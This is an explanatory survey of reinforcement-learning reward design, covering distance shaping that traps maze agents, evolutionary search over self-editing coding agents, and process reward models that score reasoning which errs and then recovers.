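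A policy that always reaches the goal is still globally optimal under this reward, because stopping anywhere else earns less than zero. But a learner has to practise a detour before it can complete it reliably, and failed attempts earn large penalties. The agent in the earlier example must go out to five metres from its goal to get round a wall. Reaching the goal earns 1, and stopping at the wall, one metre short, earns −1. If an attempt at the detour succeeds with probability p and otherwise runs out of time at the far point, its average reward is p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5, which is better than −1 only if p is above two thirds. A beginner almost never completes the detour, so training moves it towards stopping at the wall, and it then practises the detour even less.

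### The point maze and the ant maze

Trott and colleagues also used two larger mazes. The point maze is a ten-by-ten grid with exactly one path between any two squares. The agent sees its own coordinates and the goal's but not the walls, and it has 50 steps to get from the bottom left corner to a goal near the top right. In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other. A high-level policy sets a nearby target every 20 steps, and a low-level policy moves the legs towards it.

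The plain-distance agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. For comparison, other agents received only the outcome reward and one of two aids: a curiosity bonus for situations the agent predicts badly, or relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended. Each method had five training runs per maze.

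| Method | Point maze: runs that found the goal | Ant maze: runs that found the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Distance reward with Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Outcome reward with curiosity bonus | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Outcome reward with relabelling | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5, none with a high success rate |

In the point maze, the plain-distance agent always learned to use a corridor along the top that brought it near the goal but not to it. Five runs is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the contrast with Sibling Rivalry, the remedy that Trott and colleagues proposed. If the two methods were equally good and five of the ten runs in a maze succeeded, the chance that all five successes would come from Sibling Rivalry is 1 in 252. The curiosity and relabelling agents differed too little to rank. They had no misleading distance reward, and most of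 them still failed, so removing the progress reward would not have been enough.

A distance reward can also stop an agent from exploring even when the task requires no detour. In another test, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched cells on or off to copy a picture, with the number of wrong cells as the distance. A competent agent never needs to make the picture worse, but if 20 of the 169 cells should be on, a random first switch does so about seven times in eight. The plain-distance agents quickly learned to leave the switch alone and never made progress. In a *Minecraft* building task, the agent likewise stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. In both tasks, the penalty for early mistakes led agents to give up the action before they could learn to use it well.

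### Sibling Rivalry

On the bent track, Trott and colleagues could see where the agent was getting stuck, and a hand-made bonus for staying away from that point solved the task. In most tasks nobody knows in advance where the trap is. Sibling Rivalry estimates its location from the agent's own behaviour:

1. The agent attempts the same task twice, with the same policy, start and goal.
2. The place where each attempt ends becomes an "anti-goal", a place to avoid, for the other attempt.
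3. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns its distance from the anti-goal minus its distance from the goal, or zero if that number is positive.
4. The learning algorithm always uses the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It uses the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal, or if the two ended within a set distance of each other, the threshold ε.
5. After a batch of such pairs, the algorithm updates the policy and the agent tries again.

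Suppose one of two attempts ends at a wall, one metre from the goal, and the other ends four metres from the goal and 3.5 metres from the first. A reward equal to the negative distance to the goal would give them −1 and −4. Under Sibling Rivalry, the attempt at the wall gets 0, because 3.5 − 1 is positive and rewards are capped at 0, and the other gets 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. If both attempts end at the wall, each gets 0 − 1 = −1.

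With straight-line distance, −1 is also the lowest reward an attempt can get when its sibling has stopped at that wall, because the distance from any point to the goal is at most its distance to the wall plus the one metre from the wall to the goal. The wall was the most attractive place to stop short of the goal under plain distance, but stopping there now earns this lowest reward. The fourth step adds to this effect because the algorithm usually doesn't learn from the attempt that got closer to the goal, so it doesn't reinforce going to the wall.

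Once the agent starts to succeed, the extra reward disappears on its own. If one attempt reaches the goal, its end point is effectively the goal, so the two distances in the other attempt's reward cancel. A failure then earns about 0 and a success earns 1, as with the outcome reward.

The method depends on a good choice of the threshold ε, especially on long detours, where distance is most misleading and the method is most needed. In the point maze, agents with a low threshold explored too much and made slow progress, while agents with a high one settled in the same top corridor as the plain-distance agents. In straight corridors, where distance is a good guide, every threshold that Trott and colleagues tried worked, even at the longest length. In their longest U-shaped corridor, almost every point was farther from the goal in a straight line than the trap was, and success depended strongly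 on the threshold.

### Three rewards for finding a way round

Robotics researchers have since tried other ways to keep a distance reward from trapping the agent. In *LEAP*, Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026) changed how they measured the distance. They trained a simulated robot with a movable camera to find a goal on ground with pits, narrow bridges and dead ends. Before training on each terrain, they computed the minimum cost of a safe route to the goal from every position. The robot earned reward for reducing this cost but could not see the map or the cost.

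Walking round a pit then counts as progress, even when it increases the robot's straight-line distance to the goal. The robot may also have to approach a bridge to see whether it has a hole, and turn back if it does. The progress rewards for going there and back sum to zero, so the robot loses only time, apart from a small penalty per step.

The reward still penalises temporary regress somewhat, because it is the plain change in cost, without the factor γ that the shaping theorem requires. The discount factor was 0.99 and the robot made ten decisions a second, so if it loses ground and regains it two seconds later, the later reward offsets only about 82% of the earlier loss. The penalty for a trial that ends in a fall is much larger, at 2.5, while a complete route earns at most 2, including the bonus for arriving. The larger penalty makes sense because the robot can't recover from a fall.

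On unseen terrain, the robot reached the goal in 92.7% of episodes when it controlled its own camera, compared with 74.2% with a preset camera sweep and 34.5% with a fixed camera. It learned to look around without a bonus for doing so. All three versions had the same reward, so the results are evidence about camera control and don't show how much measuring distance along the real route contributed to the robot's success.

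In *GLST*, Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) kept the straight-line distance and used a running-record reward. Their robot received several goals in succession, and the record reset with each one. As with other running records, the robot loses no reward for leaving a dead end. But it still earns reward for entering one that points towards the goal, because it sets new records until it meets the wall. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, and observe that an agent with a limited view has good reason to take a reward available now over one that may never come.

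They added a penalty for being near places the robot had already visited, and the penalty grows with the number of visits. This discourages circling, but it also penalises the robot for walking back out of a dead end along the same corridor. They cleared the list of visited places with each new goal, because the best way to the next goal may lead back through places the robot has already visited.

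In mazes with five goals in a row, each up to 15 metres from the last, the robot completed 79.2% of episodes with the penalty and 70.7% without it. With goals up to 20 metres apart, the figures were 64.6% and 51.3%. Most of the additional failures without the penalty were timeouts, as one would expect if the penalty mainly reduced wandering. In these mazes, reducing circling seems to have helped the robot more than penalising useful retreats hurt it.

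An image-goal task gave a less favourable result for revisit penalties. In *Think before Go*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to navigate a scanned building to the place shown in a photograph. The basic reward was the change in walking distance to the goal. They added a penalty for every metre travelled and another for returning to any 25-centimetre cell the agent had already entered. Under the rule in their appendix, turning on the spot to look around also counts as a return, because the agent is still in a cell it has already entered.

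| Penalties | Success | Success weighted by path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.36% | 66.21% |
| Revisits only | 91.62% | 70.62% |
| Path length only | 91.43% | 68.13% |
| Both | 94.00% | 71.15% |

In the right-hand column, a failed run scores zero and a successful run scores the shortest path length divided by the length of the path taken. Dividing the average score by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs, which rose from 71% to 77% with the revisit penalty alone. The agent took shorter routes but reached the goal slightly less often. This is consistent with the penalty suppressing some useful backtracking along with the wandering.

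But the drop in success is small and may be noise. For their main results, Li and colleagues report only that the variance over three training runs was below 0.001. If they measured success as a fraction, that allows a standard deviation of up to about three percentage points. It is also unclear why two penalties that each lowered success on their own raised it when combined.

Li and colleagues warn that an agent given these penalties from the start may learn to do nothing, since standing still adds no distance to its path. They therefore trained the agent on the basic reward first, and added the penalties once it made steady progress towards goals.

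| Reward design | Going round an obstacle | Looking into a dead end and coming back | Walking in circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in route distance | Earns reward throughout | Sums to zero, apart from time | Sums to zero, apart from time |
| Running record on straight-line distance, with revisit penalty | Earns nothing until the robot beats its record | May earn reward on the way in, costs something on the way out | Costs more with each lap |
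| Change in route distance, with revisit and path-length penalties | Earns reward, less a charge per metre | Sums to zero, less both penalties | Costs both penalties |

The three teams used different robots, maps and goals, so the designs can't be ranked by their success rates. None of the tasks required the agent to fetch anything, so the experiments did not test whether a revisit penalty would discourage an agent from carrying a key back down a corridor.

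### Choosing which versions to keep

Evolutionary search scores whole candidates instead of single steps. It makes altered copies of existing candidates, tests them, and chooses which ones to copy next. If it always chooses the highest-scoring candidates, it abandons any line of candidates that has to get worse before it gets better.

In experiments published in 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes whose dead ends led towards the goal. One version of the search favoured robots that finished close to the goal. The other, novelty search, favoured robots that finished in places unlike those earlier robots had reached, regardless of their distance from the goal. On the more deceptive maze, novelty search found a way through far more reliably.

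Novelty is useful in a maze because an agent can end up in only a limited number of places, and one of them is the goal. It guarantees less when an agent can do many new but useless things. Trott and colleagues tested a related bonus in their own mazes, rewarding agents for the number of different regions they entered in an episode. The bonus helped agents find the goal slightly faster than Sibling Rivalry did, but less consistently.

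*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied evolutionary search to programs that write software. Each candidate is a coding agent, consisting of a fixed language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. A chosen agent studies its test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version then attempts tasks from a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%.

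The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. It is more likely to choose parents with high scores and few offspring, but every archived version has some chance of being chosen. Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. Later versions in the same lineage beat all their predecessors.

Some of that regress may have been bad luck in testing. Most versions attempted at most 60 tasks, and only leading candidates attempted 200. For an agent that can solve 40% of such tasks, the standard error on 60 of them is about six percentage points, so a version no worse than its parent could still score slightly lower. An archive also helps here, because it keeps a good agent that happened to score badly.

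Two further experiments changed how the system chose parents:

| Choice of parent | What happens after a drop in score | Best result on SWE-bench | Best result on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any archived version, favouring high scores and few offspring | The search can continue from the worse version or go back | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best version so far | The search never builds on the worse version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
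| Always the latest working version | The search has to build on the worse version | Very little progress | Not reported here |

Polyglot is a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, and the gap there is four tasks out of 50, so the SWE-bench result is stronger evidence. On SWE-bench, the system did best when it could either build on a version that had scored lower or return to an earlier one. A system that builds only on its best version can't take detours through lower scores, and one that builds only on its latest version has to continue from every bad edit. Still, the search that never built on a lower-scoring version nearly doubled the first agent's score, so much of the improvement didn't depend on detours.

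Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since changing its own code is a coding task. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends their system, repeated improvement depends on the two abilities increasing together. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that they often do not. An agent's current benchmark score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do.

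Their remedy is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its three descendants solve 40, 38 and 42. Agent B solves 40, and its descendants solve 48, 52 and 55. A has the higher present score, but selection by clade would choose B, because the pooled success rate is about 49% for B's clade and 42.5% for A's.

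In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system uses these pooled results to represent each clade's likely success rate as a probability distribution, which is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many. It draws a random number from each distribution and builds on the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results therefore sometimes has the highest draw even if its average is low. On both coding benchmarks, this method produced better agents than earlier self-improving systems and used less processor time.

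A clade score is closer to value than to progress, because it credits an agent with the performance of its descendants. But the system can only estimate this score by making and testing those descendants. A new agent has none, so at first its own score is the only evidence about it, and an agent that performs worse than its parent but would lead to better descendants still looks like a failure.

### What a known map can settle

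In the point maze, only one path joins any two squares, so a researcher can check exactly which moves away from the goal are necessary. The same learning algorithm solved the maze once Trott and colleagues changed the reward and which attempts the algorithm learned from, so the plain-distance agents can't have failed because the task was too hard for the algorithm.

Nobody has a comparable map of all possible coding agents. Scores dropped twice on the way to the best agent, but a different series of edits might have reached the same score without those drops.

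Maze results are weak evidence of how often such traps occur elsewhere, partly because researchers choose mazes that contain them. Trott and colleagues placed every goal in the ant maze at the far end of the corridor. Earlier versions of the task spread goals along the whole route, which makes learning considerably easier because the agent can practise on nearby goals first. The agents Trott and colleagues trained also started with no knowledge of walls or corridors. A language model has already been trained on text about locked doors and lost keys, so it may try a useful detour early enough for the outcome reward to reinforce it.

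A remedy tested on a known map can also look more practical than it is. Gökbakan and colleagues could reward progress along the real route because they had a map of the full terrain, but engineers have no such map of a half-finished program or an unfamiliar website.

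## Tests of step scores on reasoning that errs and recovers

Mathematics is a convenient place to test whether a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, gives a solution credit for recovering from a mistake. Nobody has a complete list of the routes through a mathematical problem, but people can check a written solution line by line and compare its answer with the known one. Language models trained to reason at length often write down an error and then correct it.

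### How steps get their labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* with PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators marked where each solution first went wrong. First-error labelling requires this information.

Human annotation is expensive, so many researchers now label steps using sampled completions instead. A language model receives the solution up to a given step and writes several completions, and a program counts how many reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn this count into a label. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the fraction that succeed, which estimates that model's chance of reaching the right answer from that step.

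Suppose the problem is to find the cost of fencing a garden of 8 by 15 metres at £4 a metre, and a model writes this solution:

1. The fence goes all the way round, so its length is the perimeter.
2. The perimeter is 8 + 15 = 23 metres.
3. The fence costs 23 × 4 = £92.
4. But a rectangle has two sides of each length, so the perimeter is 2 × 23 = 46 metres.
5. The fence costs 46 × 4 = £184.

Suppose also that all eight continuations succeed after step 1, three of eight after step 2, two after step 3, and all eight after step 4. Step 5 already gives the right answer.

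| Labelling method | Step 1 | Step 2 (mistake) | Step 3 | Step 4 (correction) | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error, later steps wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First error, later steps left out | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Sampled completions, hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampled completions, soft label | 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

A PRM trained on first-error labels learns either that the correction is wrong or nothing about corrections. Hard labels do not reveal the mistake. With soft labels, the mistake lowers the score by 0.625 and the correction raises it by 0.75, so the changes between steps reveal both. The changes after step 1 add up to zero because the score returns to its step 1 value.

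Hard labels also depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. If the model recovers from a mistake one time in ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations will succeed and the mistake will be labelled 1. If the problem is so hard that the model succeeds only one time in twenty even after a sound step, that step will be labelled 0 about 66% of the time.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence by having two models label the same 1,000 solutions. The models gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions. The method also takes a lot of computing, about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each.

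### Correct solutions that contain a repaired mistake

Yang and colleagues tested three public PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other each solution contained a mistake that was later corrected. The table shows how accurately each PRM judged whether the solutions were correct.

| PRM | No mistakes | Repaired mistake | Drop in percentage points |
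|---|---|---|---|
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 52 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 10 |

MathShepherd rejected nearly three quarters of the solutions that had recovered. But every solution in this test should have passed, so a PRM that approved everything would have scored 100% on both sets. Qwen's small drop may therefore partly reflect leniency. In a separate test of individual steps, Qwen approved 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it approved were correct. MathShepherd was much stricter. It approved 38% of the correct steps, and 86% of the steps it approved were correct.

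First-error labelling cannot fully explain these drops, because MathShepherd, which had the largest drop, learned from sampled completions. Yang and colleagues also point to a mismatch in the training data. Public datasets mostly contain short solutions by models that rarely corrected themselves, so they contain few examples of repaired errors for a PRM to learn from, however good the labels are.

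### Labels that continue past the first mistake

Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. A step that builds on the mistake is wrong ("error propagation"), and a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach is right ("error cessation"). The fence solution would get the labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

One published example has eleven steps and asks which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. At step 5, the model divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. It then ranks the runners using the wrong figure in steps 6 and 7. At step 8 it tries to check the division, but divides 2.5 by 4 and wrongly confirms its result. It finds the mistake at step 9 and reaches the right answer in the last two steps. Steps 5 to 8 are labelled 0 and the rest are labelled 1, so the failed check gets no credit, but the step that finds the mistake does.

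OpenAI's reasoning model o1 applied the rules, with access to the correct final answer to each problem. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of its step labels, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o, so the method needs a judge that can follow the mathematics well.

Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on 1.7 million samples labelled this way and used it to choose among 64 solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 high-school problems, its choice was correct 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next-best PRM. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, it tied with MathShepherd at eight correct. In a further AIME test, a different model wrote the solutions and at most two of the ten candidates for each problem were correct. The PRM chose correctly on 16 problems, compared with 11 for the best of the other PRMs.

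These comparisons mix the effect of the new rules with that of longer and more varied training solutions. A smaller experiment separates them better:

| Training data | MATH500, best of 64 | AIME 2024, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, with the new rules | 79.2% | 7 of 30 |
| Same solutions, cut off at the first mistake | 78.0% | 6 of 30 |
| Cut off at the first mistake, with more solutions to equalise the number of labels | 79.2% | 5 of 30 |

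On MATH500, first-error labelling did as well as labelling repairs once it had as many labels to learn from. Labelling repairs still leads by two problems on AIME, too few to show that a PRM learns something from those labels that it can't learn from others. Labelling repairs clearly yields more training data per solution, which is useful when long solutions are expensive to produce.

### Wrong steps that pass because of a later repair

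Scoring steps by sampled completions has the opposite fault to first-error labels, because it can credit a wrong step for a later repair. In the fence example, all three successful continuations after step 2 had to reject the figure of 23 metres, yet each counts as evidence that step 2 was right.

Xie and colleagues correct for this before they calculate the labels. A language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it reached the answer by explicitly revising or rejecting the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. If the model makes no errors, the hard label for step 2 falls from 1 to 0, and the soft label falls from 0.375 to 0. Step 4 keeps its label of 1 because its continuations succeed without rejecting it. The corrected hard labels are then 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the same as under the rules of Yang and colleagues.

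The correction brought the labels closer to the human ones in PRM800K. When a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote the continuations and another copy judged them, the F1 score rose from 0.521 to 0.685. F1 combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives found. Without the correction, a 32-billion-parameter model produced worse labels (F1 of 0.549) than a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics (0.698). This may be because the larger model repaired more of the mistakes it received, though the two models also differ in their training.

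Xie and colleagues then trained PRMs on the original and corrected labels and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a PRM must find the first mistake in a solution or report that there is none. The score, also called F1, combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The correction alone raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. A second stage, which repeatedly replaced labels that strongly conflicted with the PRM's predictions, raised it to 57.4. The paper's headline gain of 27 points includes both stages.

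The effect on final answers was smaller. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions to each problem, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% with the corrected labels and to 75.9% with the second stage. Taking the most common answer among the eight gave 75.8%.

Whether the original labels were faulty depends on their purpose. Xie and colleagues want a PRM to judge whether a step is correct, which shouldn't depend on who continues the solution. But a search program that decides whether to abandon an attempt needs an estimate of the attempt's chance of success, including the chance that later steps repair an error. For that purpose 0.375 is the right score after step 2, and replacing it with 0 could make the program abandon the attempt too early.

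### Why some researchers still stop at the first error

Researchers in several 2026 papers keep first-error labelling because they consider later labels unreliable. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that later steps inherit the mistake, which makes their individual correctness "ill-defined". Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give a similar reason. In step 3 of the fence solution, for example, the multiplication 23 × 4 = 92 is correct, but £92 is not the cost of the fence, so two careful annotators could disagree about how to label the step.

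This is a good reason to leave step 3 out of training, but a weaker reason to leave out step 4, which is true and corrects the mistake. It is no reason to mark step 4 as wrong. Jia and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by labelling the whole solution so far according to whether it contains an error. The false perimeter is still in the solution after step 4, so the label is still "error", and no later correction can change it.

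First-error labelling also reduces the number of possible labels. A five-step solution has six, one for each step where the first mistake might be and one for no mistake. Labelling each step right or wrong independently would allow 32 combinations. Gadetsky and colleagues use this to train a PRM without human labels or known answers. They use a language model's own probabilities to score possible positions of the first mistake, considering several solutions together. On ProcessBench, their PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model judging each solution separately.

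Jia and colleagues trained their PRM using only whether the final answer was right, assuming that a correct solution contains no wrong steps. Solutions that err and then recover violate this assumption. To test how much this matters, they replaced 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones still labelled correct. The average ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Having some solutions that err and recover in the training data may therefore do little harm to a PRM's ability to find the first mistake, but ProcessBench does not measure whether a PRM rewards the recovery.

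For solutions that do backtrack, Jia and colleagues suggest scoring only the reasoning that the solution has not withdrawn. They would represent the solution as a graph, linking each conclusion to the statements it relies on, and delete withdrawn conclusions. After step 4, the 46-metre perimeter would replace the 23-metre perimeter and the £92 cost. A PRM trained on solutions without backtracking could then score the edited version, and a fall in its estimated chance of error would count in favour of step 4. They present this as a conceptual extension and report no experiment. The method would also need a reliable way to identify withdrawn conclusions, which models do not always mark clearly.

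### Combining the step scores

To choose among whole solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number, and how it combines them can determine whether it chooses a solution that errs and then recovers. The following scores are invented for illustration.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
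| Wrong answer, mistake only half noticed by the PRM | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Recovered, PRM credits the repair | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Recovered, PRM never forgives the mistake | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | under 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

When step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the recovered solution ranks below the wrong one even if the PRM correctly credits the repair. The more confidently the PRM identifies the original mistake, the lower the recovered solution ranks. Using the last step's score ranks the recovered solution first, but only if the PRM credits repairs. Better labels and a better way of combining scores are therefore both needed.

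The mean lies between these extremes and is sensitive to padding. Adding two steps that restate the correct answer, each scoring 0.95, would raise the recovered solution's mean from 0.61 to 0.71, above that of the wrong solution. The product instead penalises length. Five steps scoring 0.95 each give 0.77, while twenty give 0.36. Solutions with repairs tend to be longer, so the product penalises them for their length as well as for the low-scoring error.

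Using the last step's score also has a drawback, because it can reduce a PRM to judging final answers. Yang and colleagues told their judge to mark the last step right only if its answer matched the known one, so their PRM learned directly to predict whether the final answer was correct. They then used its last-step score to choose among the 64 solutions. Their gains on that test may therefore come less from the labels on repairs than the paper's title suggests.

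Published results are also hard to compare because papers combine step scores in different ways. Xie and colleagues take the mean for their own PRMs, while Jia and colleagues take the product for some PRMs and the minimum for others.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the product into the PRM itself. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The score after t steps is

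S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

By this definition, a slip that the solution can still repair should not lower the score, which suits recovery better than first-error labels do. But the PRM has to estimate h(t) before it sees the repair. If it estimates a 50% chance that step 2 of the fence solution is fatal, the score halves. Step 4 then shows that the mistake was not fatal, but the score can't rise again because every factor in the product is at most 1. Zhang and colleagues use the change in the logarithm of S(t) as a shaping reward, so the reward for a repair is at most zero. In their training experiment, the model nevertheless wrote more self-checking phrases as training went on.

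### Letting the search go back

Another way to deal with mistakes is to let the program that produces the solution delete them. Many programs build a solution piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the language model's probability and the step score, and never remove anything. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) showed in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small errors in the score can accumulate when a program works this way.

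In one example, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. The letters a and b should then be equally common. Suppose the scorer overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. A program that uses these scores to choose letters will pick a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%. In a string of 100 letters this is hard to notice, since the expected number of a's is only 2.4 above 50, about half a standard deviation. In a string of 10,000 letters it is 238 above 5,000, nearly five standard deviations, so the program almost never produces a typical string.

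A scorer's feedback can also come late. In the second example, the score for each partial answer reflects every piece except the newest. It can't help choose that piece, but the score one step later shows whether the choice was good. Only a program that can go back can use this information.

Their algorithm, VGB, adapts a method that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling from very large sets. It treats partial answers as a tree and moves through it at random:

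1. From the current partial answer, give each possible next piece a weight equal to the language model's probability for it times the score of the resulting longer answer.
2. Give the option of deleting the last piece a weight equal to the score of the current partial answer.
3. With probability one half, stay put, which the proof requires. Otherwise choose one of the options with probability proportional to its weight.

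VGB tends to go back when the continuations score lower than the current partial answer. Suppose the current score is 0.6 and two equally likely next pieces each lead to a score of 0.1. The weights for going forward add up to 0.1 and the weight for going back is 0.6, so 86% of moves go back. If both continuations scored 0.6, half of the moves would go back. Half also go back when all scores are accurate, because the true value of a partial answer is the average value of its continuations.

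Backtracking this often makes VGB slow, but it also stops the errors from accumulating. Suppose a complete answer has H pieces, every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, and complete answers get exact scores. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that VGB can then produce complete answers that follow the intended distribution as closely as desired, in a number of moves that grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a pass-or-fail task, this means that correct answers appear in the same proportions as if the language model had written many answers and a checker had thrown out the wrong ones.

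A run may stop at an incomplete answer, so the program may need to repeat it a number of times proportional to H, bringing the total to about H³ moves. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a modification reduces this to H². They also prove a weaker result, with a bound of about H⁵ moves, for scores that are accurate only on average. In that case, most of the answers VGB should produce are guaranteed not to be much rarer than they should be.

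The guarantee is of little use with a PRM that keeps scoring a solution low after its mistake has been corrected. If a solution has recovered and is certain to succeed, but the PRM scores it at 0.1, the score is wrong by a factor of ten and the bound on the number of moves grows by a factor of 10,000. VGB can avoid some of these cases because it deletes a bad step instead of writing a correction after it, so the mistake is no longer there to lower the score. But the language model may also write a mistake and its correction as part of the text, and the PRM then has to score both.

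In the experiments, VGB stopped at the first complete answer, a shortcut that the proof does not cover. One task was to complete strings of nested brackets that began with a pattern rare in the model's training data. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with two methods that choose among candidate blocks of text, across many block sizes and numbers of candidates. No setting of those methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

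Another task was to write valid test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better than the forward-only method, with an error of 69.8 (standard error about 8) compared with 92.2 (standard error about 7). The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the number of distinct ones.

VGB also helped in a test without a trained scorer, where the task was to write an English sentence of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) without the letter e. The score was zero once an e had appeared, and otherwise depended only on how many tokens remained. A forward-only program can avoid each e, but it may already have begun a phrase that has no natural ending without one, whereas VGB can delete such a phrase. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings.

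These benefits mostly required more computation, and the main experiments did not include mathematical problems. VGB also must be able to return exactly to an earlier state. This is easy with text that nobody has acted on, but an agent cannot undo sending an email or dropping a cup.

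## Tests of progress scores on agents and robots that meet setbacks

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests step scores on agents that answer questions about data files by writing and running code.

Such an agent often starts without knowing what a file contains. In one run, it tried to read an entry called "dataset", and the interpreter returned an error because no such entry existed. An agent can usually recover from this by looking up the real names. Qiu and colleagues collected such failed steps from runs that still ended with the right answer, and used three existing PRMs to score those steps. The PRMs often gave them low scores, as if the agent could not recover from the errors.

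Every run in this test succeeded, so the test shows that the PRMs penalise some useful failures, but not that a failed command should leave a score unchanged. A somewhat lower score after a failed command is fair if agents that guess wrongly also tend to get the wrong answer.

In another run, a PRM made the opposite mistake. The agent's code was supposed to draw a coloured zone around proposed roads on a map, but the zone was missing. The program still reported that it had saved the picture, and the PRM marked the step correct. A PRM that only reads the code and its messages can easily miss a silent error like this.

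### Choosing among sixteen attempts

DABStep is a benchmark of 450 data-analysis questions, most of them hard. Qiu and colleagues had the same agent attempt each question several times and compared ways of choosing one of the attempts. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Way of choosing | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the answer | 34.66 | 37.11 | 38.00 |
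| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.56 | 26.89 | 24.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.22 | 31.33 | 29.11 |
| GenPRM-32B | 32.66 | 33.11 | 34.22 |
| The agent's own language model as scorer | 35.55 | 37.56 | 39.77 |
| DataPRM | 37.11 | 39.77 | 40.89 |

Choosing at random would give about the same accuracy however many attempts there were. The smaller Qwen PRM got worse as the number of attempts grew, so it must have been scoring wrong attempts above right ones. It had accepted most of the repaired mathematical solutions in the test by Yang and colleagues, but that tolerance did not carry over to data analysis. The results don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from penalising useful failures and how much from missing silent errors.

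DataPRM, which Qiu and colleagues built for this work, has only 4 billion parameters. Before it scores a step, it can write and run code to inspect the data and query other models about documents and images. At 16 attempts, it beat majority voting by 13 questions and the agent's own, much larger model by five. With these checks, it used about 21,500 tokens per sample, three times as many as GenPRM.

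### A score between right and wrong

DataPRM gives 1 to a sound step that advances the analysis and 0 to an error from which the run cannot recover. It gives 0.5 to an error that the agent can correct from feedback, such as a wrong column name.

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues derive these levels from a formula:

R = 0.5 × G + 0.5 × I

G is 1 if the step makes progress on the task and 0 otherwise. I is 1 if the agent learns more than some small amount about its environment from the result. A wrong guess at a column name makes no progress but rules out a name, so it scores 0.5. The agent learns nothing by repeating the guess, so the repeat scores 0. The formula distinguishes useful trials from wandering, which a count of failed commands cannot do.

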